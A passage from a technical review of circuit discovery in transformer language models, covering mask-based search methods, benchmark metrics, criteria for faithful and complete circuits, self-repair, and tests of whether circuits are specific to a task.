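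$$\sum_u \left[\, m_{uv}\, z_u + (1-m_{uv})\, z'_u \,\right].$$

An edge with mask 1 carries its normal signal, and one with mask 0 carries the signal from the contrast prompt.

A mask of zeros and ones has no slope, so gradient descent can't train it directly. Edge Pruning therefore gives each edge a trainable number, adds random noise, and squashes the result into a value $s$ between 0 and 1. The mask is

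$$m = \min(1, \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1)).$$

An edge's mask value is exactly 0 when $s$ is below 1/12 and exactly 1 when $s$ is above 11/12. In between, it rises steadily with $s$, so the gradient can raise or lower it. Because of the noise, an edge whose trainable number is near the middle is sometimes mostly on and sometimes mostly off, and training moves that number towards whichever works better.

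The loss is the KL divergence between the model and the masked model plus $\lambda_1(t-r) + \lambda_2(t-r)^2$, where $r$ is the share of edges removed and $t$ is a target that rises during training. Training also raises $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ while $r$ is below $t$. The method adds a second mask that can switch off all of a component's outgoing edges at once, because the search had trouble reaching small circuits with edge masks alone. After a set amount of training, the edges with a mask above a cut-off such as 0.5 form the circuit.

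On a version of IOI with many sentence templates, Bhaskar and colleagues found circuits that were as faithful as those from the next-best method but had 2.65 times fewer edges. Their method uses more memory than ordinary pruning because every component receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, but it worked with 100,000 training examples and on CodeLlama-13B. They prompted CodeLlama-13B to evaluate Boolean expressions, either with an instruction or with worked examples, and found a circuit for each type of prompt. Each circuit had about 0.04% of the model's edges and performed about as well as the full model. The two circuits shared 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, and the shared edges alone performed better than chance.

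DiscoGP, the method of Yu and colleagues, trains masks over edges and individual weights and sets whatever it removes to zero. It also draws a noisy value $s$ for each mask, but it rounds $s$ to 0 or 1 when it runs the model and ignores the rounding when it computes gradients. This trick, the straight-through estimator, means that training always tests a real subgraph rather than a blend. For a circuit $C$, the loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \lambda_c \mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$, with

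$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} = -\sum_i \log p_C(\hat y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{complete}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i,k} \log p_{G\setminus C}(y_k \mid x_i).$$

The first term is small when the circuit alone gives the full model's answer $\hat y_i$. The second is small when the model without the circuit spreads its probability evenly over the $K$ possible answers. The third is the average chance that an edge or weight stays in the circuit, so it measures the circuit's size.

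With everything else set to zero, DiscoGP's subgraphs answered 98.5% of factual questions correctly, compared with 0.1% for ACDC's circuits. Removing the subgraph reduced accuracy on grammatical agreement to 26% for DiscoGP and 54.6% for ACDC. The comparison is biased toward DiscoGP because ACDC selects edges under a milder ablation than zeroing.

Masks can keep small contributions that a ranked list would drop. If one edge scores 0.5 and twenty others score 0.1 each, a cut-off at 0.2 removes all twenty, although together they contribute four times as much as the one that stays. A mask can keep them as a group, because removing enough of them raises the loss. But each edge adds the same amount to the size penalty, so a strong enough penalty removes weak contributors first.

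### Why none of these objectives rewards specificity

Every objective above favours small circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour on one task. Suppose one edge carries something that every task needs and another carries something that only this task needs. If ablating either edge harms performance on this task equally, ACDC, the attribution methods and the learned masks cannot distinguish the task-specific edge from the shared one. A tight limit on circuit size may even favour shared edges, because a few edges into an early MLP block can restore much of the model's performance.

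DiscoGP's completeness term favours keeping shared components even more strongly. It rewards a circuit whose removal ruins the task, and removing something that all tasks depend on easily does that. Yu and colleagues found that their search kept every MLP block for IOI. The blocks may do something specific to names, but the loss would have favoured keeping them even if they didn't.

Interchange ablation leaves out supporting computation that is the same on both prompts. But the edge into the first MLP block still counts as part of the circuit, because the block's output changes whenever a word changes.

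A penalty on sharing would be easy to add to a mask. Chen and colleagues extended DiscoGP with the term

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in R}\sigma(l_e),$$

where $R$ is a set of edges to avoid, $|E|$ is the number of edges in the graph, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is the chance that edge $e$ stays in. They filled $R$ with an earlier circuit for the same task, to look for alternatives. One could fill it with other tasks' circuits instead, but the penalty would then also push out operations that the tasks really do reuse. Li and Subramani leave the design of attribution methods that take specificity into account as an open question.

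### How the methods compare

The standard comparison is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*. It has four tasks (IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions) and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Instead of judging a single circuit, it takes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plots their faithfulness $f$, which is 1 for a circuit that matches the full model, against the share of edges $k$. Two metrics summarise the curve:

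$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that behave like the model, whether that makes them better or worse at the task.

EAP-IG did best on average on both. The table gives CMD for some of the methods, including two from a competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition.

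| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Integrated gradients on whole nodes | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| A learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
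| Ensemble (2025) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Better edge selection (2025) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Node-level circuits score poorly partly because the benchmark counts a node as all its outgoing edges. The weak results of exact patching on Qwen are more surprising. One possible reason is that Mueller and colleagues could not run it on as many prompts. They also point out that the effect of ablating edges one at a time may not predict that of ablating many together.

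The ensemble averages three variants of EAP with a run of Edge Pruning that starts from EAP-IG scores. It had the highest CPR of the submissions on the three model-task pairs it was entered for. The edge-selection method in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) rescores the edges on resampled prompts and drops those whose scores keep changing sign. It did especially well on CMD, though on multiple choice in Llama 3.1 8B its 0.45 was worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. Arad and colleagues name no overall winner.

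Small differences in CMD are hard to interpret. Both metrics give half of the total weight to circuits with 50% to 100% of the edges, and only a hundredth to circuits with less than 1%. A method whose circuits failed completely below 1% and were perfect from there on would have a CMD of 0.01. Researchers usually want circuits with about 1% or 2% of the edges, but results at those sizes have little effect on CMD.

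CPR has a different problem, since it rewards circuits that outdo the model. A perfect copy of the model would score 1, but on IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG scored 1.85 and the ensemble scored 2.43. These circuits prefer the right name far more strongly than the model does, probably because they leave out heads that reduce that preference.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, criticise both the metrics and the practice of scoring parts one at a time. In the IOI circuit, exact patching gave the backup name movers a score of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, because the backups take over when the name movers are ablated. Holding some of the later heads at their original values during the ablation kept those heads from compensating, and the name movers then scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

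Their method, JuntaLearner, builds on this result. It draws random sets of heads, ablates each set while holding some later heads fixed, and increasingly favours the sets whose removal does the most damage. The sets start large and shrink, and one run ranks all heads. On five tasks in three models, it beat EAP-IG on both damage to the target task and that damage minus the average damage to the other tasks. The second measure is a test of specificity that MIB lacks, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues use it only to evaluate finished circuits. JuntaLearner trains on the target task alone, so its objective does not penalize ranking heads highly when other tasks depend on them.

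## Testing the circuit against the model

A search returns a subgraph even if the model doesn't work that way, so researchers still have to test it. Most tests derive from three criteria that Wang and colleagues defined for the IOI circuit.

### Three criteria

Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average logit difference on the task. To measure $F(C)$, one ablates everything outside the circuit. The circuit is faithful if

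$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. The IOI circuit misses the model's average of 3.56 by 0.46, which is where its score of 87% comes from.

A faithful circuit can still leave out parts that the model uses. Suppose a model computes an answer along two identical, separate routes and needs only one of them. A circuit with one route is perfectly faithful. To expose the missing route, Wang and colleagues remove the same set of parts $K$ from both the circuit and the model. The circuit is complete if

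$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every $K \subseteq C$. If $K$ is the whole of the one-route circuit, nothing remains of the circuit, but the model still answers correctly along its other route.

The third criterion, minimality, applies to each node $v$ in the circuit. There must be some set $K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$ for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

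is large. Without $K$, redundant parts would look useless. A backup name mover may matter only after the other heads that copy names are gone, so $K$ should contain those heads.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test them all. Wang and colleagues instead tested random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built node by node by a greedy search that tried to maximize the gap. The IOI circuit did well on the first two kinds, but the greedy search found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain most of them. In the minimality test, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's value for some choice of $K$, though several changed it by only slightly more than that.

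They also tested a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers and with fewer induction and duplicate token heads. Its logit difference differed from the model's by only 0.1, so judged by faithfulness alone, it is better than the full circuit. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads showed that it was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps between each circuit and the model.

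### Where the criteria mislead

Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, constructed small models in which the formulas disagree with their plain meaning. In one of them, node A performs the task by itself. Two other nodes always output +1 and −1, and the model adds up all three outputs. The constants cancel, but if only one of them is present, the answer is wrong. With zero ablation and a score of 1 for correct performance, the criteria give these results:

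| Circuit | Score $F$ | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, +1, −1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, +1 | 0 | No | No | Yes |

The first circuit counts as minimal even though two of its three nodes are unnecessary, because removing either constant alone ruins the answer. The third is incomplete, and removing a node makes it complete. Completeness includes faithfulness as the special case in which $K$ is empty, so any unfaithful circuit is also incomplete, even if it has too many nodes.

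Whether a circuit is minimal also depends on the choice of units. If one node produces both constants, removing it changes nothing, so the full circuit is no longer minimal. Dividing a component into finer parts can therefore make a circuit pass a minimality test it would otherwise fail.

Another weakness is that $F$ is an average. If the model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit's is 8 on one and 0 on the other, the circuit looks perfectly faithful but is wrong about both. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's scores varied widely between prompts, with even the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. Because scores above 100% on some prompts can offset low scores on others, Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* looks for the inputs on which a circuit's predictions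 differ most from the model's. The IOI and docstring circuits behaved differently from the model even on ordinary prompts from their tasks.

A score above 100% usually means the circuit leaves out parts that lower the model's performance, such as the negative name movers. Scores can also fall below zero. Rai and colleagues used EAP to find a circuit in GPT-2 for IOI prompts with three people, but it scored −0.85 on those same prompts.

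### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

Testing a circuit involves judging how large a gap between the circuit and the model is acceptable. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced this judgement with statistical tests of three properties of an ideal circuit: it preserves the model's mechanism, contains all of it, and has no redundant edges.

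For the first property, they count how often the circuit scores higher than the model on a prompt. If the two are equivalent, this should happen on about half the prompts, and the test allows anything between 40% and 60%. For the second, they remove the circuit and check whether the remaining model's score on a prompt is statistically independent of the full model's score. If the scores are still related, something relevant to the task remains outside the circuit. For the third, they add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of the added edges. They repeat this to estimate how much removing an irrelevant edge typically changes the score. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it changes the score no more than that.

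They tested circuits in two transformers compiled from known programs and four circuits that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Share of "x" so far (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (small trained model) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstrings (small trained model) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
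| IOI (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Continuing "from 1517 to 15" (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test fails a circuit that always scores slightly lower than the model but passes one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest. A circuit passes each test unless the data show a violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the first two tests miss a real violation.

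Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit, and about half from the circuit for continuing years, with little loss of faithfulness. As they removed more edges from the IOI circuit, faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell, which they attribute to components such as the negative name movers.

They also ran easier tests against random circuits. The two GPT-2 circuits are far from arbitrary, since both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Removing any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than removing random edges from outside it. But with interchange ablation, though not with zero ablation, removing either GPT-2 circuit disrupted the output more than removing every edge in the model did. Damage after removal is therefore a poor measure of a circuit's quality on its own.

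### Backup heads and self-repair

The completeness criterion exists mainly because models compensate for missing parts. In IOI, eight backup name movers compensate when the name movers are removed. Even with the name movers intact, four of the eight behaved much like them, while the others attended to the names in different ways. Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

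Such self-repair also occurs outside IOI. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes it in models recalling facts, where removing one attention layer caused another to contribute more. It is then unclear which layer is responsible for the answer, the one that contributes in the intact model or the one that compensates for its removal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair on general text. If a head directly adds 2 to a logit but ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.5, other parts of the model have made up 1.5. Self-repair occurred for many heads in the later layers of several model families, although it was rarely complete. The study concluded that the process is noisy and probably has no single mechanism.

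Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They argue that the compensating parts do not switch on at all. These parts oppose the main signal in the intact model, and removing the signal also removes the opposition. Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the model's total effect on the verdict. They set these neurons to values between the one on a true statement and the one on its false counterpart, and measured how much a later part $r$ contributed to the correct verdict. The contribution followed a straight line,

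$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 for the intact signal, 0 for the midpoint between the two statements and −1 for the opposite signal. Suppose $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -2$. In the intact model, the part lowers the correct answer's lead by 1.5. With the signal neutralised, it raises the lead by 0.5. Someone who compared only these two points would conclude that a dormant backup had woken up, but the same coefficient applies throughout.

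Of 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues chose parts that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold for a model's parts in general. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the response at values in between. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method can reach followed the law, and all seven opposed the signal. The law fails beyond $\lambda = -1$, where the response levels off.

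If they are right, many apparent backups are active in the intact model, and a complete circuit has to include them. Yet leaving them out can make the circuit perform the task better, as in the smaller IOI circuit, so a search that rewards task performance will tend to drop them.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort redundancy by how two parts combine. The parts form an AND gate if a later component needs both, an OR gate if either is enough, and an ADDER gate if each adds its own share. The gates a search finds depend on the direction of the intervention. *Noising* starts from a clean run and replaces a part's output with its value on the contrast prompt. *Denoising* starts from a run on the contrast prompt and restores the part's clean value.

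Two redundant heads might have outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ that are each 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt. A later component that computes $\min(1, h_1 + h_2)$ acts as an OR gate. The table also shows an AND gate, $\max(0, h_1 + h_2 - 1)$, and an ADDER gate, $h_1 + h_2$.

| State of the heads | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
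| Only head 2 clean | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only head 1 clean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither clean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising either head alone moves us from the first row to one of the middle rows. The OR output stays at 1, so both heads look irrelevant. A greedy search such as ACDC removes the first head it tests and then has to keep the second, so the order of testing determines which head it keeps.

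Denoising starts from the bottom row. Restoring either head alone raises the OR output from 0 to 1, so denoising finds both heads. But it misses the AND gate, because restoring one head there leaves the output at 0. Both experiments use the same two middle rows and differ only in the row we compare them with.

The smallest faithful circuit therefore contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge of each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour contains every edge of the OR gates but only one edge of each AND gate. So a search for a small, faithful circuit will leave out redundant parts that the model uses.

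Chen, Yang and colleagues run both kinds of search and label edges that only noising finds as AND, edges that only denoising finds as OR, and edges that both find as ADDER. The two circuits must have about the same number of edges, or some ADDER edges will appear in only one circuit and be mislabeled. In the IOI circuit, OR gates mostly joined heads of the same class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, while AND gates mostly joined heads of different classes. These labels describe how the output responds to ablation, and the components are not Boolean gates.

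Combining the two searches also made the circuits more stable. When Edge Pruning was run with 30 random seeds to find IOI circuits of 5,000 edges, the circuits it found by noising alone differed from one another in about 510 more edges than those from the combined search. The difference was 127 edges for ACDC and about 15 for EAP. Part of the improvement for Edge Pruning may come from the averaging of two separately trained masks in its combined version. Removing the combined circuits hurt task performance more than removing noising circuits of the same size, but the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful. Chen, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes any practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

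They suggest using the labels when tasks share edges and their circuits seem to conflict. If an edge in task A's circuit has to be removed for the sake of task B, task A stays intact as long as the edge belongs to an OR gate in task A and the gate's other edge is kept.

### What exactness would demand

Each of the criteria so far captures part of what people mean by an exact circuit, but the field has no single metric called exactness. An exact circuit would give the same outputs as the model on a stated set of inputs, and by the same internal steps. It would contain all the parts the model uses for the behaviour and no others.

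Faithfulness tests whether the circuit's outputs match the model's, usually on average. Completeness tests whether the circuit contains all the components the model uses, and minimality tests whether it contains only those components. Completeness also indirectly tests whether the circuit follows the same steps as the model, since a circuit that works differently is likely to respond differently when the same components are ablated. When components are redundant, the smallest faithful circuit leaves some of them out, so a circuit with all and only the components the model uses will often be larger than a minimal one.

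A circuit account needs to state which inputs it covers, because it can be right on one set and incomplete on another. The IOI account implies that the model should make more errors if both names appear twice, for example when an extra sentence about Mary comes just before John gives something away. Wang and colleagues found that the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability in 23% of cases, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4%. The prediction was correct, but the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the published circuit doesn't explain.

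"The same internal steps" is the hardest demand to make precise. Geiger (2025) does this with the theory of causal abstraction. Roughly, a simple description matches a network if changing a variable in the description has the same effect as making the corresponding change inside the network. In this theory, faithfulness is a matter of degree, and circuit analysis, path patching and causal scrubbing can all be described in the same terms.

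### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, comes closest to testing the steps directly. It works backwards from the output and swaps in values from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that the swap makes no difference. If the hypothesis is right, making all these swaps together should leave the model's performance unchanged.

One test used a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of both kinds, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. On a scale where 100% is the model's own performance and 0% is performance with shuffled labels, the hypothesis scored 88% when it specified how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it instead included details of the third head, and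 72% when it included both. A simple account of induction in a two-layer model scored 35%. The score rose to 86% after the researchers revised the account to let the heads match three tokens in a row and to include several routes through the first layer.

The method meets the demands of exactness only in part:

- **Outputs and inputs.** It uses a stated dataset but compares average performance, so errors on different inputs can cancel.
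- **Steps.** It cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, so a node may pass under the wrong description.
- **All.** A hypothesis that ignores parts working against the right answer can score well because the replacements disable those parts.
- **Only.** A vague hypothesis permits fewer replacements. One that treats the whole network as a single step passes perfectly and explains nothing.

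Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis until its score changes as much as possible, which would expose some of these omissions. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, later wrote that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model larger than a toy model. The results helped persuade the group to give up interpretability research. In another comment, one of the developers admitted to being confused about what the percentages mean. A score of 72% indicates that something is missing, but not whether it is a detail or a different mechanism.

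### Circuits with provable guarantees

All the tests above rely on samples. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit stays close to its model on a whole continuous region of inputs. Let $f_G$ be the model and $f_C$ the circuit, with everything outside the circuit fixed at the values $\alpha$. The first guarantee is

$$\|f_C(z \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta$$

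for every input $z$ within a small distance of some reference input. To prove it, they join the circuit and the model into one network with a shared input and use a verification program to bound the difference between their outputs. A second guarantee keeps the input fixed and varies $\alpha$ over all the values that the excluded parts can take on a region of inputs. This removes the dependence on one particular ablation value, though the researcher still has to choose the region.

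They tested this on small image classifiers, with single neurons or convolutional filters as units. The first column of figures gives the share of circuits found by an ordinary sampling-based search that satisfied the first guarantee.

| Images | Ordinary circuits that satisfy it | Mean size, ordinary search | Mean size, guaranteed | Mean time, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
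| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runways) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The guaranteed circuits are only slightly larger, but the ordinary search takes less than a second. Verification programs cannot yet handle large language models. Text poses a further difficulty, because most points near a token's embedding don't correspond to any token, so a guarantee for the whole region covers inputs the model never receives.

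Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four kinds of minimality, which clears up the problem with the cancelling constants. Their example has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Six nodes compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0, where $\oplus$ (exclusive or) gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The output combines all six with $\oplus$, and equal terms cancel, so it is always $x_2$.

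| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one node is indispensable | Nodes 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | No single node can go | Nodes 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | No node or group of nodes can go | Nodes 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | Node 1 |

The circuit with A and the two constants is locally minimal but not subset-minimal, because the constants can be removed only together. Removing nodes one at a time always reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that this property holds when a circuit must satisfy both guarantees and the regions meet certain conditions. It doesn't hold for average logit differences, as the negative name movers show.

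One way to find the smallest circuit is to look for sets of parts whose removal makes every possible circuit fail. A cardinally minimal circuit is a smallest set that includes at least one part from each of these sets. If two heads form an OR gate, the behaviour breaks only when both are removed, so the smallest circuit needs just one of them. A circuit can therefore be proven minimal and still leave out a part the model uses.

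The guarantees also don't cover internal steps. In the six-node example, one circuit gets $x_2$ directly from node 1, while the other uses nodes 2 and 4 to cancel $x_1$ and obtain $x_2$. Both circuits match the model on every input. Pruned circuits in language models can also reach the model's answer by a different computation from the model's own.

### Where sharing makes "only" ambiguous

A circuit should contain all the parts the model uses for a task, and only those parts. Shared components barely complicate the first requirement. If the task needs head 4.11, the head belongs in the circuit, even if other tasks also need it. The second requirement is less clear, because some of what a shared component does may serve other tasks.

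In the earlier example, a head writes the vector (3, 2). If the IOI circuit reads only the first number and another task's circuit reads only the second, an IOI circuit that includes the whole head also includes the 2. None of Wang and colleagues' criteria detects this. The logit difference is the same with or without the 2, and the minimality test removes the whole head, which hurts performance on the task, so the head counts as necessary. The circuit therefore contains only components that the task uses, but one of them also writes in a direction that the task doesn't use.

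Exactness can apply to edges, directions or weights instead of whole components, so that the circuit contains all and only those the task uses. In the example, the circuit would include the head's edge to the IOI reader and exclude its edge to the other reader, or keep the first direction and set the second to zero. This answers the objection for co-location, as long as the operations use different edges, directions or weights.

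Finer units, however, make a circuit harder to test. More parts can cancel each other's effects, so removing one part at a time becomes a less reliable test of minimality, and one has to remove groups as well. There are also far more subsets to check for completeness. In superposition, directions overlap slightly, so a direction that mainly serves one task carries a little of another's signal. Whether the other task's circuit should include that direction depends on how large an error one tolerates. Choosing ablations adversarially makes the test stricter, but the test still needs a tolerance.

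When two tasks reuse the same operation, dividing the model into finer units doesn't separate their circuits. This is a problem only if a circuit's parts must serve no other task. An exact circuit can share parts with other tasks, as long as its own task uses every part. For example, a previous token head that does the same thing for IOI and for repeated sequences can belong to an exact circuit for each. To learn whether removing one of these circuits would harm the other task, we have to measure the damage to both tasks.

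## Testing whether the circuit is specific to its task

A circuit can be faithful, complete and minimal and still consist largely of computation that the model performs on almost any prompt. Ablating the first MLP block of GPT-2 small ruins its performance on IOI, but would also ruin its performance on most other tasks. A test of specificity therefore needs to include other tasks, preferably unrelated ones.

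### The procedure

1. Choose several unrelated tasks that the model performs well above chance. A model that is already guessing has no accuracy to lose.
2. Find a circuit for each task with the same units, search method, ablation and circuit size.
3. Compute the overlap of every pair of circuits. Compare it with the overlap of random sets and with that of two circuits found on separate halves of one task's prompts.
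4. Ablate each circuit in the full model and measure the accuracy on every task. A specific circuit damages its own task much more than the other circuits damage it.
5. Split each pair of circuits into a shared core and two exclusive parts, and ablate the three sets separately.

The last step is to ablate the core and the part exclusive to task A separately, and compare the effects on both tasks. If ablating the core ruins performance on both tasks while ablating the exclusive part harms only A, then A's circuit has both shared and task-specific parts. If ablating the exclusive part harms both tasks equally, or neither, then nothing in the circuit distinguishes A from B.

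### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose each of two circuits is a random selection of a fraction $p$ of the model's $n$ parts. On average they share $p^2n$ parts, and $2pn - p^2n$ parts are in at least one of them. The expected overlap is therefore about

$$\frac{p^2 n}{2pn - p^2 n} = \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

If two circuits are chosen at random and each contains 10% of the model's components, the number of components they share divided by the number in either circuit is about 0.1/1.9, or 0.053. For circuits with 40% of the components it is about 0.25, so large circuits overlap considerably even if they are unrelated.

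This baseline assumes that a search is equally likely to select any component, but many searches select MLP blocks at a much higher rate than heads. Llama-3.2-3B has 672 heads and only 28 MLP blocks. Two random circuits with 50 heads and 20 blocks each would share about 50 × 50/672 = 3.7 heads and 20 × 20/28 = 14.3 blocks. They would share 18 of the 122 components that appear in either circuit, an overlap of 0.15, although each circuit still has 10% of the model's components. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads and 26 blocks, two random circuits with 2 heads and 22 blocks each would overlap by 0.63. A baseline for whole components should therefore match the number of heads and the number of MLP blocks separately.

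### Overlap as evidence of a shared algorithm

The first studies to compare circuits treated overlap as a sign that two tasks use the same algorithm. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared IOI with Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium. A Colored Objects prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one of them. In both tasks, duplicate token and induction heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads copy the answer from the prompt. Between these steps, the IOI circuit uses inhibition heads to steer the movers away from the repeated name, whereas the Colored Objects circuit uses "content gatherer" heads to direct the movers to the object the question is about.

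The two circuits share 25 of the 32 heads that appear in either, an overlap of 0.78. Random circuits of the same size would overlap by about 0.04. For comparison, Merullo and colleagues analysed two less similar tasks. The circuit for continuing a year shares 3 of its 18 components with the IOI circuit, and the circuit for naming a country's capital shares 4 of its 16. Dividing instead by the number of components that appear in either circuit, as for the 0.78, gives overlaps of about 0.07 and 0.10.

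Merullo and colleagues then tested the shared heads in GPT-2 Medium by changing what they attended to. The model answers only 49.6% of Colored Objects prompts correctly, although it always names one of the three colours. The inhibition heads are active on these prompts, but they attend to right and wrong colours alike. When the researchers forced three inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only the negative mover head gave 78.1%.

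The rise in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the intervention uses the right answer to set where the heads attend, and the negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The mover heads' response is more informative. They attended less to the wrong colours, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. This is good evidence of reuse, because it shows that the inhibition heads can steer the movers among colours as they do among names.

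Two tasks can also use the same mechanism without sharing many of their most important heads. In GPT-2 Large, five of the ten most important heads for IOI are also among the top ten for Colored Objects. In GPT-2 XL, the two top tens share no heads, but five of the top IOI heads act as movers or negative movers on both tasks. Larger models have more heads that can perform the same function, so different heads may rank highest for each task.

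In *Interpreting Shared Circuits for Ordered Sequence Prediction in a Large Language Model*, Lan and Barez (2023) studied the three sequence-continuation tasks whose circuits in GPT-2 small all contain heads 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1. They ran each task's circuit on other tasks. The circuit for numerals recovered 48% of the model's logit difference on number words and 114% on months. The IOI circuit scored between −7% and −16% on the three tasks, so not every circuit transfers to them.

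In Llama-2-7B, Lan and Barez ablated the heads they had found for sequence continuation and tested the model on arithmetic. The model failed on 92–100% of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20–33% when random heads were ablated instead. They conclude that arithmetic and sequence continuation share circuits. But ablating heads that the model uses on nearly every prompt would also do more damage than ablating random heads. Ruling this out would require ablating the same heads on prompts that involve neither numbers nor sequences.

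### Combining circuits

Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, used tasks whose relationships are known in advance. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters on ten string operations, such as copying a string, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. For each operation, they learned a mask over the output coordinates of the attention and feed-forward modules, and mean-ablated everything outside the circuit.

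Most pairs of circuits overlap by 0.20 to 0.30, but some overlap is expected by chance because the circuits are large. The largest, for putting the second of two strings first, keeps 39% of the coordinates, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 0.24. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting a string overlap more, by 0.36 to 0.42, but they transfer to other tasks less well than several circuits with lower overlap.

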